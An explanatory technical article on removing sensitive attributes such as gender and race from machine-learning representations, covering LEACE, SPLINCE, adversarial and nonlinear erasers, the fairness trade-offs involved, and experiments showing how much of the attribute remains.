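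The guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. A developer computes the averages from that sample, so the groups' averages will still differ a little on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the original signal is strong, the squared distance left between the averages grows with the number of entries in the representation and shrinks as the fitting sample grows. The researchers applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four vision models, using attributes such as high cheekbones as stand-ins for sensitive ones. Linear probes trained and tested on the fitting data always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The guarantee requires this score, so it confirms little more than that the software works. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model.

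### Four points with equal averages

Consider four people whose representations have two numbers each.

| | Representations | Average | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Group B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The groups have equal averages, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE does not change it. But the sign of the product identifies each person's group, and a small neural network can easily learn this rule. On the celebrity photographs, nonlinear probes averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 after LEACE.

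Even a linear rule can partly separate the groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose two numbers add up to more than 1. It approves (1, 1) and refuses the other three, so half of group A and nobody in group B gets a loan. Guessing "A" for approved applicants and "B" for refused ones is right three times out of four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. *LEACE* describes guardedness as equivalent to statistical parity for linear classifiers, but the parity is in the groups' average scores, and their approval rates can still differ once a lender applies a cut-off.

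### What a classifier's decisions can reveal

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied classifiers trained on guarded representations, in which linear predictors can't find a given attribute, such as gender. They proved that the decisions of a two-class linear classifier, such as one that labels reviews positive or negative, can't reveal that attribute either. Someone guessing gender from the label can ignore the label and always guess the same gender, or guess one gender for "positive" and the other for "negative". The second strategy amounts to applying a linear cut-off to the representation, and no linear cut-off helps to predict gender.

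The proof assumes that each predictor outputs only two confidence levels, such as 80% for the group it predicts and 20% for the other. The loss then depends only on how many guesses are right. The four points don't satisfy the theorem's condition, because the lender's cut-off guesses the group correctly for three of them. Equal averages alone therefore don't prevent a leak through a two-class classifier.

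A related result in the same paper limits how much a linear classifier's approval rates can differ between groups. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear cut-off can guess a person's group with more than 51% accuracy. If a linear classifier approves a fraction a of one group and b of the other, the best guess of a person's group from the decision is right with probability 1/2 + |a − b|/2. This can't exceed 51%, so the approval rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. This limit can fail when the groups differ in size. If group A makes up 90% of applicants, a classifier could approve half of group A and nobody in group B, and guessing the group from its decisions would still be no more accurate than always guessing "A".

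With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. Imagine a classifier that predicts one of four professions from the four-point representation, using these weights:

- doctor: (1, 1)
- nurse: (−1, 1)
- teacher: (−1, −1)
- lawyer: (1, −1)

The classifier takes the dot product of each weight vector with the representation and picks the profession with the highest score. The point (1, 1) scores 2 for doctor, 0 for nurse, −2 for teacher and 0 for lawyer. Each of the four points gets a different profession, so everyone labelled a doctor or teacher belongs to group A, and everyone labelled a nurse or lawyer belongs to group B. Each score is linear and has the same average in both groups, but picking the highest score is not linear.

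Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally that if flat boundaries divide the representations into regions that each contain members of only one group, then some linear classifier with enough classes reveals the group almost perfectly. Their proof doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce such a classifier.

### The cost of equal approval rates

Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B qualify for a loan, and the lender's decisions are independent of group, so both groups have the same approval rate r. If r is below 60%, the lender must wrongly refuse at least 60% − r of group A. If r is above 30%, it must wrongly approve at least r − 30% of group B.

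| Approval rate in both groups | Lowest possible error rate, group A | Lowest possible error rate, group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 45% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

No approval rate brings the sum below 0.3. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for any representation and any classifier. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their true rates:

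error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A) − P(Y = 1 | B)|

At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the difference or more, which is 0.15 here. This bound does not depend on group size. If group B makes up 5% of applicants and the lender approves 60% of all applicants, the overall error rate could be as low as 1.5% even though 30% of the decisions about group B are wrong.

Equal error rates don't imply equalized odds. If a lender must approve 45% of each group, the most accurate one approves 75% of the qualified people in group A and none of the unqualified. In group B, it approves all of the qualified people and 21% of the unqualified. The error rate is 15% in both groups, but the errors are all wrongful refusals in group A and all wrongful approvals in group B.

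The bound, like equalized odds, is only meaningful if the recorded outcomes are accurate. If the 60% and 30% come from biased past decisions, some of the predictions counted as errors are corrections of those decisions.

If the groups' approval rates are allowed to differ, the minimum sum of their error rates falls by the size of that difference. For example, a 10-point gap in approval rates lowers the minimum from 0.3 to 0.2.

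The bound can also be far below the errors a model makes anyway. Zhao and Gordon predicted who had a high income in 1994 US census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained one ordinary network and several with an adversary, which had more weight in each successive network.

| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Demographic-parity gap | Difference between the error rates |
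|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.112 |

The theorem required the errors to sum to at least 0.008, but the ordinary network's errors already summed to 0.275. On these data, giving the adversary a weight of 5 closed most of the parity gap and added only 0.020 to that sum. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 but barely narrowed the gap further.

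Zhao and Gordon also proved a more favourable result, an upper bound on the difference between two groups' error rates. The bound is the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. If the labels have no noise and the same rule is best for both groups, matching the representations also makes the error rates similar. In the census experiment, the gap in error rates hardly narrowed, which Zhao and Gordon attribute to noisy labels and to different best rules for men and women.

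### Erasing overall or within each task label

Equal average representations don't force equal approval rates, so a linearly guarded representation can avoid Zhao and Gordon's bound. A developer aiming for equalized odds may also want the attribute to be unreadable among the qualified and among the unqualified, as well as in the whole population. But He and colleagues proved that linear guardedness can't hold both overall and within each task label if the task and the attribute are associated and the representation keeps a linear signal about the task.

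The proof uses the law of total covariance. When a population is split into parts, the overall covariance of two quantities is the average covariance inside the parts plus the covariance between the parts' averages. Splitting by the task label (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified) gives

Cov(x, g) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of people who qualify. Within the two labels, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between representation and group, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average representations, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are group A's shares.

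Overall linear guardedness makes the left-hand side zero, so

(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

If the representation keeps a linear task signal, μ₁ and μ₀ differ. If task and group are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. When both conditions hold, the right-hand side is nonzero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. A linear probe can then still predict the group better than a constant guess within at least one of the two labels.

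The lending example illustrates this leak. Suppose the groups are equally large and a representation consists of two numbers: y, which is 1 for qualified people and 0 for others, and the group marker g. The group averages are (0.6, 1) and (0.3, 0), which differ by (0.3, 1). After LEACE removes this direction, only the combination y − 0.3g remains.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 0.7 | 1 |
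| Unqualified | −0.3 | 0 |
| Group average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two groups have the same average score, but members of group A score 0.3 lower than equally qualified members of group B. A cut-off of 0.5 gives perfectly accurate decisions and approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, the same rates as without erasure. A cut-off of 0.8 approves every qualified person in group B and nobody in group A.

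Erasure also makes some comparisons between groups harder. It shrinks the lead of a qualified person in group A over an unqualified person in group B from 1 point to 0.7, so with noisy real data a linear classifier will confuse such people more often. He and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how much LEACE reduces accuracy. On 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, comparisons between groups accounted for 76% to 80% of the AUROC that linear classifiers lost. The loss from these comparisons averaged only 0.011 to 0.014, but it reached 0.031 to 0.039 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

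A developer can instead keep the task information and accept that group averages may still differ. Task-conditional LEACE, a variant by He and colleagues, removes the directions that reveal the group within each label. In the example, it would delete the marker g and keep y. Qualified people would then score 1 and unqualified people 0 in both groups, while the group averages would stay at 0.6 and 0.3. The variant needs data labelled for both task and attribute. It guarantees only linear guardedness within each label, and only on the data used to fit it. Their paper also tests it on hospital X-rays, where task and attribute were strongly associated.

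The conflict remains even if nonlinear traces of group are removed too. Suppose a larger share of one group is qualified, and a score helps predict who qualifies but is independent of group within each label. The two groups then have different distributions of scores, so the score is not independent of group in the population as a whole. When qualification rates differ, a score that is independent of group overall therefore cannot be both useful and independent of group within each label.

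### Preserving the task signal

If removal damages the task signal, a natural remedy is to require that it stay intact. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with SPLINCE, which an early version of the paper spells SPLICE. Like LEACE, it looks for the smallest change to the representation that achieves linear guardedness. It adds the condition that the covariance between the representation and the task label must not change. In symbols, the projection P has to satisfy

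P·Cov(x, g) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

This is possible for two groups and a two-class task unless both covariances point along the same line.

Holstege and colleagues proved that the extra condition often makes no difference. LEACE and SPLINCE lead to exactly the same predictions if a developer retrains a linear classifier on the altered representation without penalizing large weights, because both methods delete the same direction and differ only in how they arrange the remaining information.

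In the lending example, let s = y − 0.3g. Apart from constants, LEACE turns each person's representation into (s, 0), while SPLINCE turns it into (1.1s, 0.33s). The factors 1.1 and 0.33 restore the original covariances with y, but both versions contain only s, so any linear signal destroyed by the deletion is missing from both. A classifier that gives s a weight of 11 after LEACE makes the same decisions as one that gives the first number a weight of 10 after SPLINCE.

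Training often penalises large weights, and the arrangement does matter then, because a classifier can use a stretched signal with smaller weights. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments with such a penalty, classifiers were more accurate with SPLINCE than with LEACE when the task and attribute were strongly associated.

The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE also matters when the final layer isn't retrained, as is usual with language models. Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 2 7B linked professions to "he" rather than "she", separating stereotypes from words with a definite gender, such as "waitress". A one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 in the original model, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For definite gender, the figures were 15.7, 12.1 and 24.3. SPLINCE therefore kept the legitimate information but exaggerated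 its effect, which shows that preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. They have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better than LEACE, and they report that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

SPLINCE also can't avoid the conflict that He and colleagues identified. It keeps a linear task signal by design, so whenever the task and the attribute are associated, it leaves the attribute linearly readable within at least one label.

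### Removing every trace

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive when no predictor of any kind can recover the attribute. Write X for the original representation, Z for the altered one and A for the group. Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, and entropy, H, measures how many bits it takes to describe a quantity. The limit is

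if I(Z; A) = 0, then I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

If an altered representation reveals nothing about the group, it can keep at most as much information as remains in the original once the group is known. Each bit it keeps beyond this limit reveals at least one bit about the group.

Suppose that half of each group qualifies and that X takes four equally likely values: qualified A, unqualified A, qualified B and unqualified B. Describing X takes 2 bits, but only 1 bit once the group is known. An eraser can keep that bit by recording whether a person qualifies. It could also use these two codes:

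| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Code 1 | Code 2 |
| Group B | Code 2 | Code 1 |

Both solutions reach the limit, and neither code reveals anything about a person's group. But a lender who approves everyone with code 1 approves all the qualified people in group A, none of the qualified people in group B, and all the unqualified people in group B. This satisfies demographic parity exactly but violates equalized odds as much as possible. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) makes the same general point, that an attribute that is unpredictable in the population may still be exploitable among people with the same true outcome. The theorem limits how many bits an eraser can keep but doesn't ensure that they are the useful ones.

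The paper also makes two strict assumptions, that there are finitely many possible representations and that none occurs in both groups. An eraser can reach the limit if both groups have the same set of probabilities, in any order, as in this example. Otherwise, the paper's method assigns some outputs at random, so two identical applicants could receive different representations.

The method also requires the probability of every representation in each group. For word vectors and GPT-4 text embeddings, the researchers estimated these probabilities from samples, so the perfect guarantee no longer strictly applied.

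### One representation for many tasks

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every later use. This matters because companies often share one representation among many users, and it would be convenient to clean it only once.

A change in the population can be enough to break demographic parity. If a decision rule doesn't give everyone the same decision, there are always some members of one group whom it approves and some members of the other whom it refuses. At a bank branch with only these applicants, the rule would approve 100% of one group and 0% of the other. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of parity for such a rule in every population. Real branches will rarely be so extreme, and the theorem doesn't predict how much parity suffers under ordinary changes.

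For equalized odds, the problem arises even if the population stays fixed. Suppose a representation supports perfectly accurate classifiers for two tasks, and the true rates differ between groups in at least one of them. Lechner and colleagues proved that such a representation can't also guarantee equalized odds on both tasks for every classifier built on it, because the guarantee would have to cover a user who applies the classifier for one task to the other.

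A short calculation shows why. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the groups' true rates on the two tasks. If the first classifier satisfies equalized odds when judged on the second task, then d₁ = k·d₂, where k is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate on that task. Likewise, if the second classifier satisfies equalized odds when judged on the first task, then d₂ = m·d₁, where m is the corresponding difference for that classifier. Substituting gives d₁ = km·d₁. Unless the two tasks are identical or exact opposites, k and m lie strictly between −1 and 1, so d₁ and d₂ must both be zero.

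Lechner and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer deletes a single feature. If the user wants to discriminate, deletion can never make the worst possible outcome worse, because it only removes options. If the user only wants accurate predictions, deletion can widen or narrow the equalized-odds gap, depending on which other features remain. For example, deleting a certificate harms qualified people in one group if it is the only evidence of their ability. If other features already show their ability and the certificate mainly helps the other group, deleting it might narrow the gap. Deletion can have either effect even when the feature is unrelated to both group and outcome, so nobody can judge a feature's effect on fairness in isolation.

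These results depend on the guarantee being very broad. Shen and colleagues showed that a narrower guarantee can hold if the population doesn't change and the guarantee covers only tasks that the representation predicts well. They measured how far apart the two groups' representations are, and how much the representations of people with different task labels overlap. If both numbers are small, demographic parity, equalized odds and several calibration measures all hold approximately, even for tasks the developer didn't know about. The two numbers can't both be zero when the groups' true rates differ. The lender who approves everyone with code 1 falls outside the guarantee, because the codes don't predict who qualifies across the whole population.

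### The size of the leak in trained models

A proof that a leak is possible, or even unavoidable, doesn't show how large it is. Ravfogel and colleagues tested their theorems on BERT representations of biographies after removing gender with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear classifier that predicts gender from the result. For 15 random pairs of professions, they trained ordinary classifiers to tell the two professions apart. The predicted professions revealed much less about gender than the original representations did. Two-class classifiers built specifically to reveal gender leaked more, because the erasure didn't carry over perfectly to new biographies.

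With four to eight classes, specially built classifiers recovered gender almost completely, but they were not designed to predict professions. The result shows what a determined user could extract, but it does not establish how much information about gender an ordinary classifier for many professions would reveal.

The celebrity photographs help separate the unavoidable linear leak from other leakage. With the vision model CLIP, a linear probe that was also given the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.579 after LEACE, and 0.619 for the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations. This increase fits He and colleagues' equation, in which a stronger association forces more information about the attribute to remain among examples with the same task label.

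The strongest probes given the task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the vision model. Nonlinear probes without the label scored about as high. Most of what the probes with the label recovered therefore came from nonlinear traces, which LEACE does not target, and had little to do with the conflict between overall and within-label erasure.

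## Experiments that try to recover the removed attribute

Several years before LEACE was published with a proof, researchers were already testing removal by trying to recover the attribute. They remove the attribute, freeze the altered representations and train a new predictor on them. If it predicts the attribute better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the removal was incomplete. In another version of the test, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors by distance, without using labels, and the researchers check whether the groups match the attribute.

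Testing whether the attribute can be recovered requires a predictor that was not used to remove it. Nullspace projection stops when its own classifiers can no longer predict the attribute, and adversarial training aims to make its adversary fail at the same task, so neither failure is independent evidence that the attribute is gone.

### What remains after deleting the gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tried to recover gender from two debiased word embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing. The other was GN-GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018. GN-GloVe's training pushes most of the gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. It also pushes the rest of each gender-neutral word's vector toward a right angle with the gender direction.

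Both embeddings had lost most of their bias by the standard measure, which is overlap with the he–she direction. Gonen and Goldberg used the same measure on the original embeddings to identify which words had leaned male or female. GN-GloVe has no earlier version, so they used an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same text. They left out words with a definite gender, such as "mother" and "queen".

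They then ran these tests:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 words that had leaned furthest towards each gender and let an algorithm sort them into two clusters.
- **Classification.** They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000.
- **Neighbours.** For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's original bias. They repeated the test for professions alone.

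| | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

In the first two rows, the classifier did much better on the debiased vectors than the 50% expected from guessing. On GN-GloVe, its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

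Gonen and Goldberg also repeated an older association test with first names. In both debiased embeddings, female names were still closer to family words and male names to career words, by more than chance would explain. Female names were also closer to arts words when the test compared arts with mathematics or with science, although the arts and science result was only just significant for the Google News embedding (p = 0.047).

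Their explanation is that the gender direction measures a word's gender association without determining it. The vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he" because of the contexts in which people use the word, and those contexts shape the whole vector. As in the invented four-word example, debiasing leaves most pairs of words about as similar as they were, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist". Deleting the direction therefore leaves other information about gender in the vectors, much as deleting the group column from the lender's records leaves the postcodes.

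One objection is that the clusters partly reflect topics. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male-leaning ones included "teammates" and "knee surgery". Sports words would sit close together even in text without any stereotypes, so the 92.5% figure doesn't measure stereotyping alone. This objection applies less to the results for professions, which also show the largest drop for the Google News embedding. But either kind of clustering can cause the harm that worried Gonen and Goldberg. A CV-screening model that learns from past hiring to favour some male-leaning words can extend that preference to neighbouring words.

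### Leakage past a trained adversary

A year earlier, Elazar and Goldberg had found a similar problem with adversarial training. They balanced their dataset of tweets so that each group was equally common within each task label. Guessing the attribute from the task label alone would therefore be right 50% of the time.

After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained an "attacker", a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the experiment with sentiment and race, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, even though the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, which would suggest perfect removal.

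| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The "mention" task is to tell whether a tweet originally addressed another user. The method removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, measured in percentage points above guessing. For gender, it removed about a sixth and lowered task accuracy by two points.

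The attacker probably outperforms the adversary because it is trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary is trained on one that keeps changing.

The attacker did even better, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. This case is more realistic because a deployed system mostly processes new text. All the stronger adversaries tested reduced the leakage somewhat, but none eliminated it. When the adversary's weight in training was above 5, accuracy on the main task never exceeded 50%.

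Race is an extreme case because the labels came partly from the wording of the tweets, so the attribute is close to dialect. The gender and age labels came from people who had looked at users' profiles, but information about those attributes also remained after the attempt to remove it.

### Bias scores that disagree

The same question arises for language models, which compute a different vector for a word in each sentence where it appears. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared three debiasing methods on BERT-large. Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words. Sent-debias applies the hard-debiasing projection to the model's output vectors. Counterfactual data augmentation retrains the model on text with the genders swapped.

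They used two common bias scores. SEAT compares the vectors of stereotyped words with those of gendered words, while LPBS compares the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" in sentences such as "_ is a doctor". They also added their own recovery test. They trained a probe to tell female words such as "she" and "woman" from male ones, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. If the vectors of these words contain no gender information, the probe should match the stereotype half the time.

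| | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Data augmentation | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Lower scores mean less bias in every column. Context-debias removed most of the bias measured by SEAT but increased the bias measured by LPBS. Sent-debias did not reduce the SEAT score but cut the LPBS score by more than half. A developer could truthfully report success with either method by choosing the score that improved.

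The last two columns help explain what Sent-debias does. Confidence, the average distance of the probe's output from 0.5, fell by nine-tenths, while accuracy hardly changed. The method seems to have shrunk the difference between female-leaning and male-leaning words without mixing the two groups. A classifier trained on these vectors can undo the shrinking by using larger weights. A second language model, ALBERT-large, showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 0.83 to 0.82.

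Context-debias lowered the probe's accuracy to 0.62, so not every method just hides the signal. But when Tokpo and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on the models, none of the three methods narrowed the gaps in true-positive rates much.

Debiasing can make a bias easier to recover. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied shortcuts in language tasks, not social bias. They tested methods that train a model to make predictions that don't depend on a known shortcut. The more strongly the training discouraged this dependence, the more easily a probe could extract the shortcut from the model's representations. One possible reason is that a model has to detect a shortcut to correct for it, much as Lohaus and colleagues' networks separated the groups internally to treat them more equally. These methods work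 on predictions and don't delete anything, so the finding is little guide to how projection or LEACE would perform, but it does show that better predictions don't imply that the information is gone.

### Why probes are a poor guide to removal

Nullspace projection and adversarial training both use a classifier to locate the attribute. This works only if the classifier relies on the attribute itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier often doesn't, even under very favourable conditions.

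Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is positive for nurses and negative for engineers, and the second is positive for women and negative for men.

| | Original | After one projection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Female engineer | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

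A gender classifier that uses only the second number makes no mistakes, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from the nearest people, the female nurse and the male engineer. A classifier that adds the two numbers also makes no mistakes, but its boundary is 1.41 away from everyone. Standard training tends to find the boundary with the widest margin, so it produces the second classifier. The projection then deletes the sum of the two numbers, which mixes gender and profession.

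Before the projection, a rule that labels everyone with a positive first number a nurse was always correct and did not use gender. After the projection, the rule still classifies the male nurse correctly but misclassifies the female nurse. Gender information also remains, because the female engineer and the male nurse still differ on the second number. Another projection removes that difference along with all the remaining information.

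Kumar and colleagues proved that a gender classifier will use task features when they help to separate the people whose gender is hardest to classify, even if the gender features alone would give 100% accuracy. They also proved that enough rounds of projection can erase the whole representation, and that adversarial training can favor an encoder that keeps the attribute. The proofs assume that the attribute and the task are encoded in separate dimensions of the representation, which makes removing the attribute easier than it is in a real network.

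The experiments covered three language datasets and a synthetic one. As the correlation between task and attribute grew, nullspace projection removed more of the task information, until the main classifier did no better than chance. The experiments also included classifiers that didn't use the attribute to begin with. After projection, these classifiers either used it or became less accurate, no matter how weak the correlation was. On most datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the attribute as ordinary training did.

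This weakens some of the evidence from amnesic probing, the method that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used to find out what BERT relies on. If accuracy falls after a projection, the model may have been using the attribute, or the projection may have damaged something correlated with the attribute. A control that deletes random directions doesn't rule out the second explanation, because random directions have no particular tendency to align with the task.

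The problem is how the probe picks the direction. In the example, the average woman is at (0, 2) and the average man is at (0, −2), so projecting out the difference between the averages would remove gender and leave profession unchanged. This works because the four combinations of gender and profession are equally common. If most nurses were women, the averages would also differ on profession.

A recovery test can also overstate how much of the attribute remains, because a probe can score well using only correlated information. Suppose a dataset contains 500 nurses, of whom 450 are women, and 500 surgeons, of whom 400 are men. Someone who knows only each person's profession can guess their gender correctly 85% of the time. A representation that contains only profession would therefore fail a recovery test badly. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing their probe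 on balanced data, even when they had deliberately unbalanced the data for the main task.

### Nonlinear erasers and the Bias in Bios dataset

Since a linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces, as in the example of the four points with equal averages, recent work tries to make the whole distribution of representations the same in every group. The usual benchmark is Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies, each labeled with a gender (male or female) and one of 28 professions. The version in common use has 399,423 biographies. Roughly 30% are of professors, and about 54% are of men, so always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time. An eraser should bring the accuracy of gender prediction down to about 54% and keep the accuracy of profession prediction as high as possible.

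Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection, as earlier methods did, but choose it by comparing entire distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, uses a similarity k that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance, and minimises

MMD² = (average k within group A) + (average k within group B) − 2 × (average k between A and B)

If the two distributions are the same, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to their own, and MMD² is zero. For the four points, if k is 0.5 for neighbouring corners and 0.25 for opposite ones, and each point stands for many people, the average similarity is 0.625 within each group and 0.5 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.25, although the two groups have the same mean. LEOPARD lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep, and it works better if LEACE removes the linear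 signal first.

Obliviator, the method in Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, isn't limited to projections. It trains a series of small networks, each of which alters the output of the one before. A measure called HSIC guides them. It compares every pair of people and checks whether those with similar representations also tend to have the same gender:

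HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K holds the similarities between the n representations, L holds the similarities between their gender labels, and H subtracts averages. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the representations and gender labels are independent. Each network lowers the HSIC between its output and gender while keeping its output's HSIC high with the original representation and, if the developer has them, with the profession labels.

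*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the same penalty but preserves the other information differently. An encoder turns the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the original from the code and the gender label. Because the decoder gets the gender separately, the code doesn't have to contain it, but must contain everything else. The method uses no profession labels.

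The table gives results for BERT representations of the biographies. FaRM and KRaM are nonlinear erasers from 2022 and 2023.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
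| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

In 2025, near-complete erasure with LEOPARD lowered profession accuracy by 26 points. By October 2026, researchers could reduce recovery of the removed attribute to nearly chance level with a loss of about 6 points. The newest figures are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, though they did this for every method they tested.

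How much accuracy is lost also depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to erase gender from the representations of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world, which is only partly right. If men and women differ in how often they work in each profession, no representation that is fully independent of gender can predict profession perfectly, for the reason Zhao and Gordon gave. But most of the loss that earlier erasure methods caused was evidently avoidable.

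Erasing an attribute harms the main task more when the data are unbalanced. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race did more damage to sentiment prediction when they made 80% of the happy tweets African-American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English. Less complete erasure does less harm. On a small Llama model, one setting of the encoder and decoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, close to the original 83%, but probes could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy.

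### How much a failed recovery proves

When a probe recovers the attribute no better than guessing, the attribute may still be present, because a stronger probe might find it. Simai and colleagues used neural networks with five hidden layers as probes, trained each one from three starting points and counted the highest score. They point out that much of the earlier work relied on a standard network with a single hidden layer, which makes erasure look more complete than it is.

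KRaM may be an example. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test, which used the standard software, predictions of the removed attribute after KRaM were within 3 points of guessing. Akbari and colleagues took the highest score from several nonlinear probes. On the same dataset, that score was 8 points above guessing for even the best of the earlier erasers, a group that included KRaM, and 14 points above when they had first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. Differences in how the two teams implemented the methods may explain part of the discrepancy.

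The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure. Saillenfest and Lemberger report both probe accuracy and description length, which reflects how hard the attribute is for a probe to learn. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions hid gender better than FaRM as measured by probe accuracy (54.1% against 58.8%), but FaRM was clearly better by description length.

The amount of data can also change the result. Simai and colleagues tested directly whether their codes for tweets were independent of race, using 20 separate samples of each size. If the codes were independent, about one sample in 20 should still fail the test by chance.

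| Samples in which the test detected race | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention dataset, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention dataset, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment dataset, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment dataset, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

A researcher with 1,000 tweets would have concluded that race had been removed. The remaining dependence on race is weak, but a company with millions of records could detect it.

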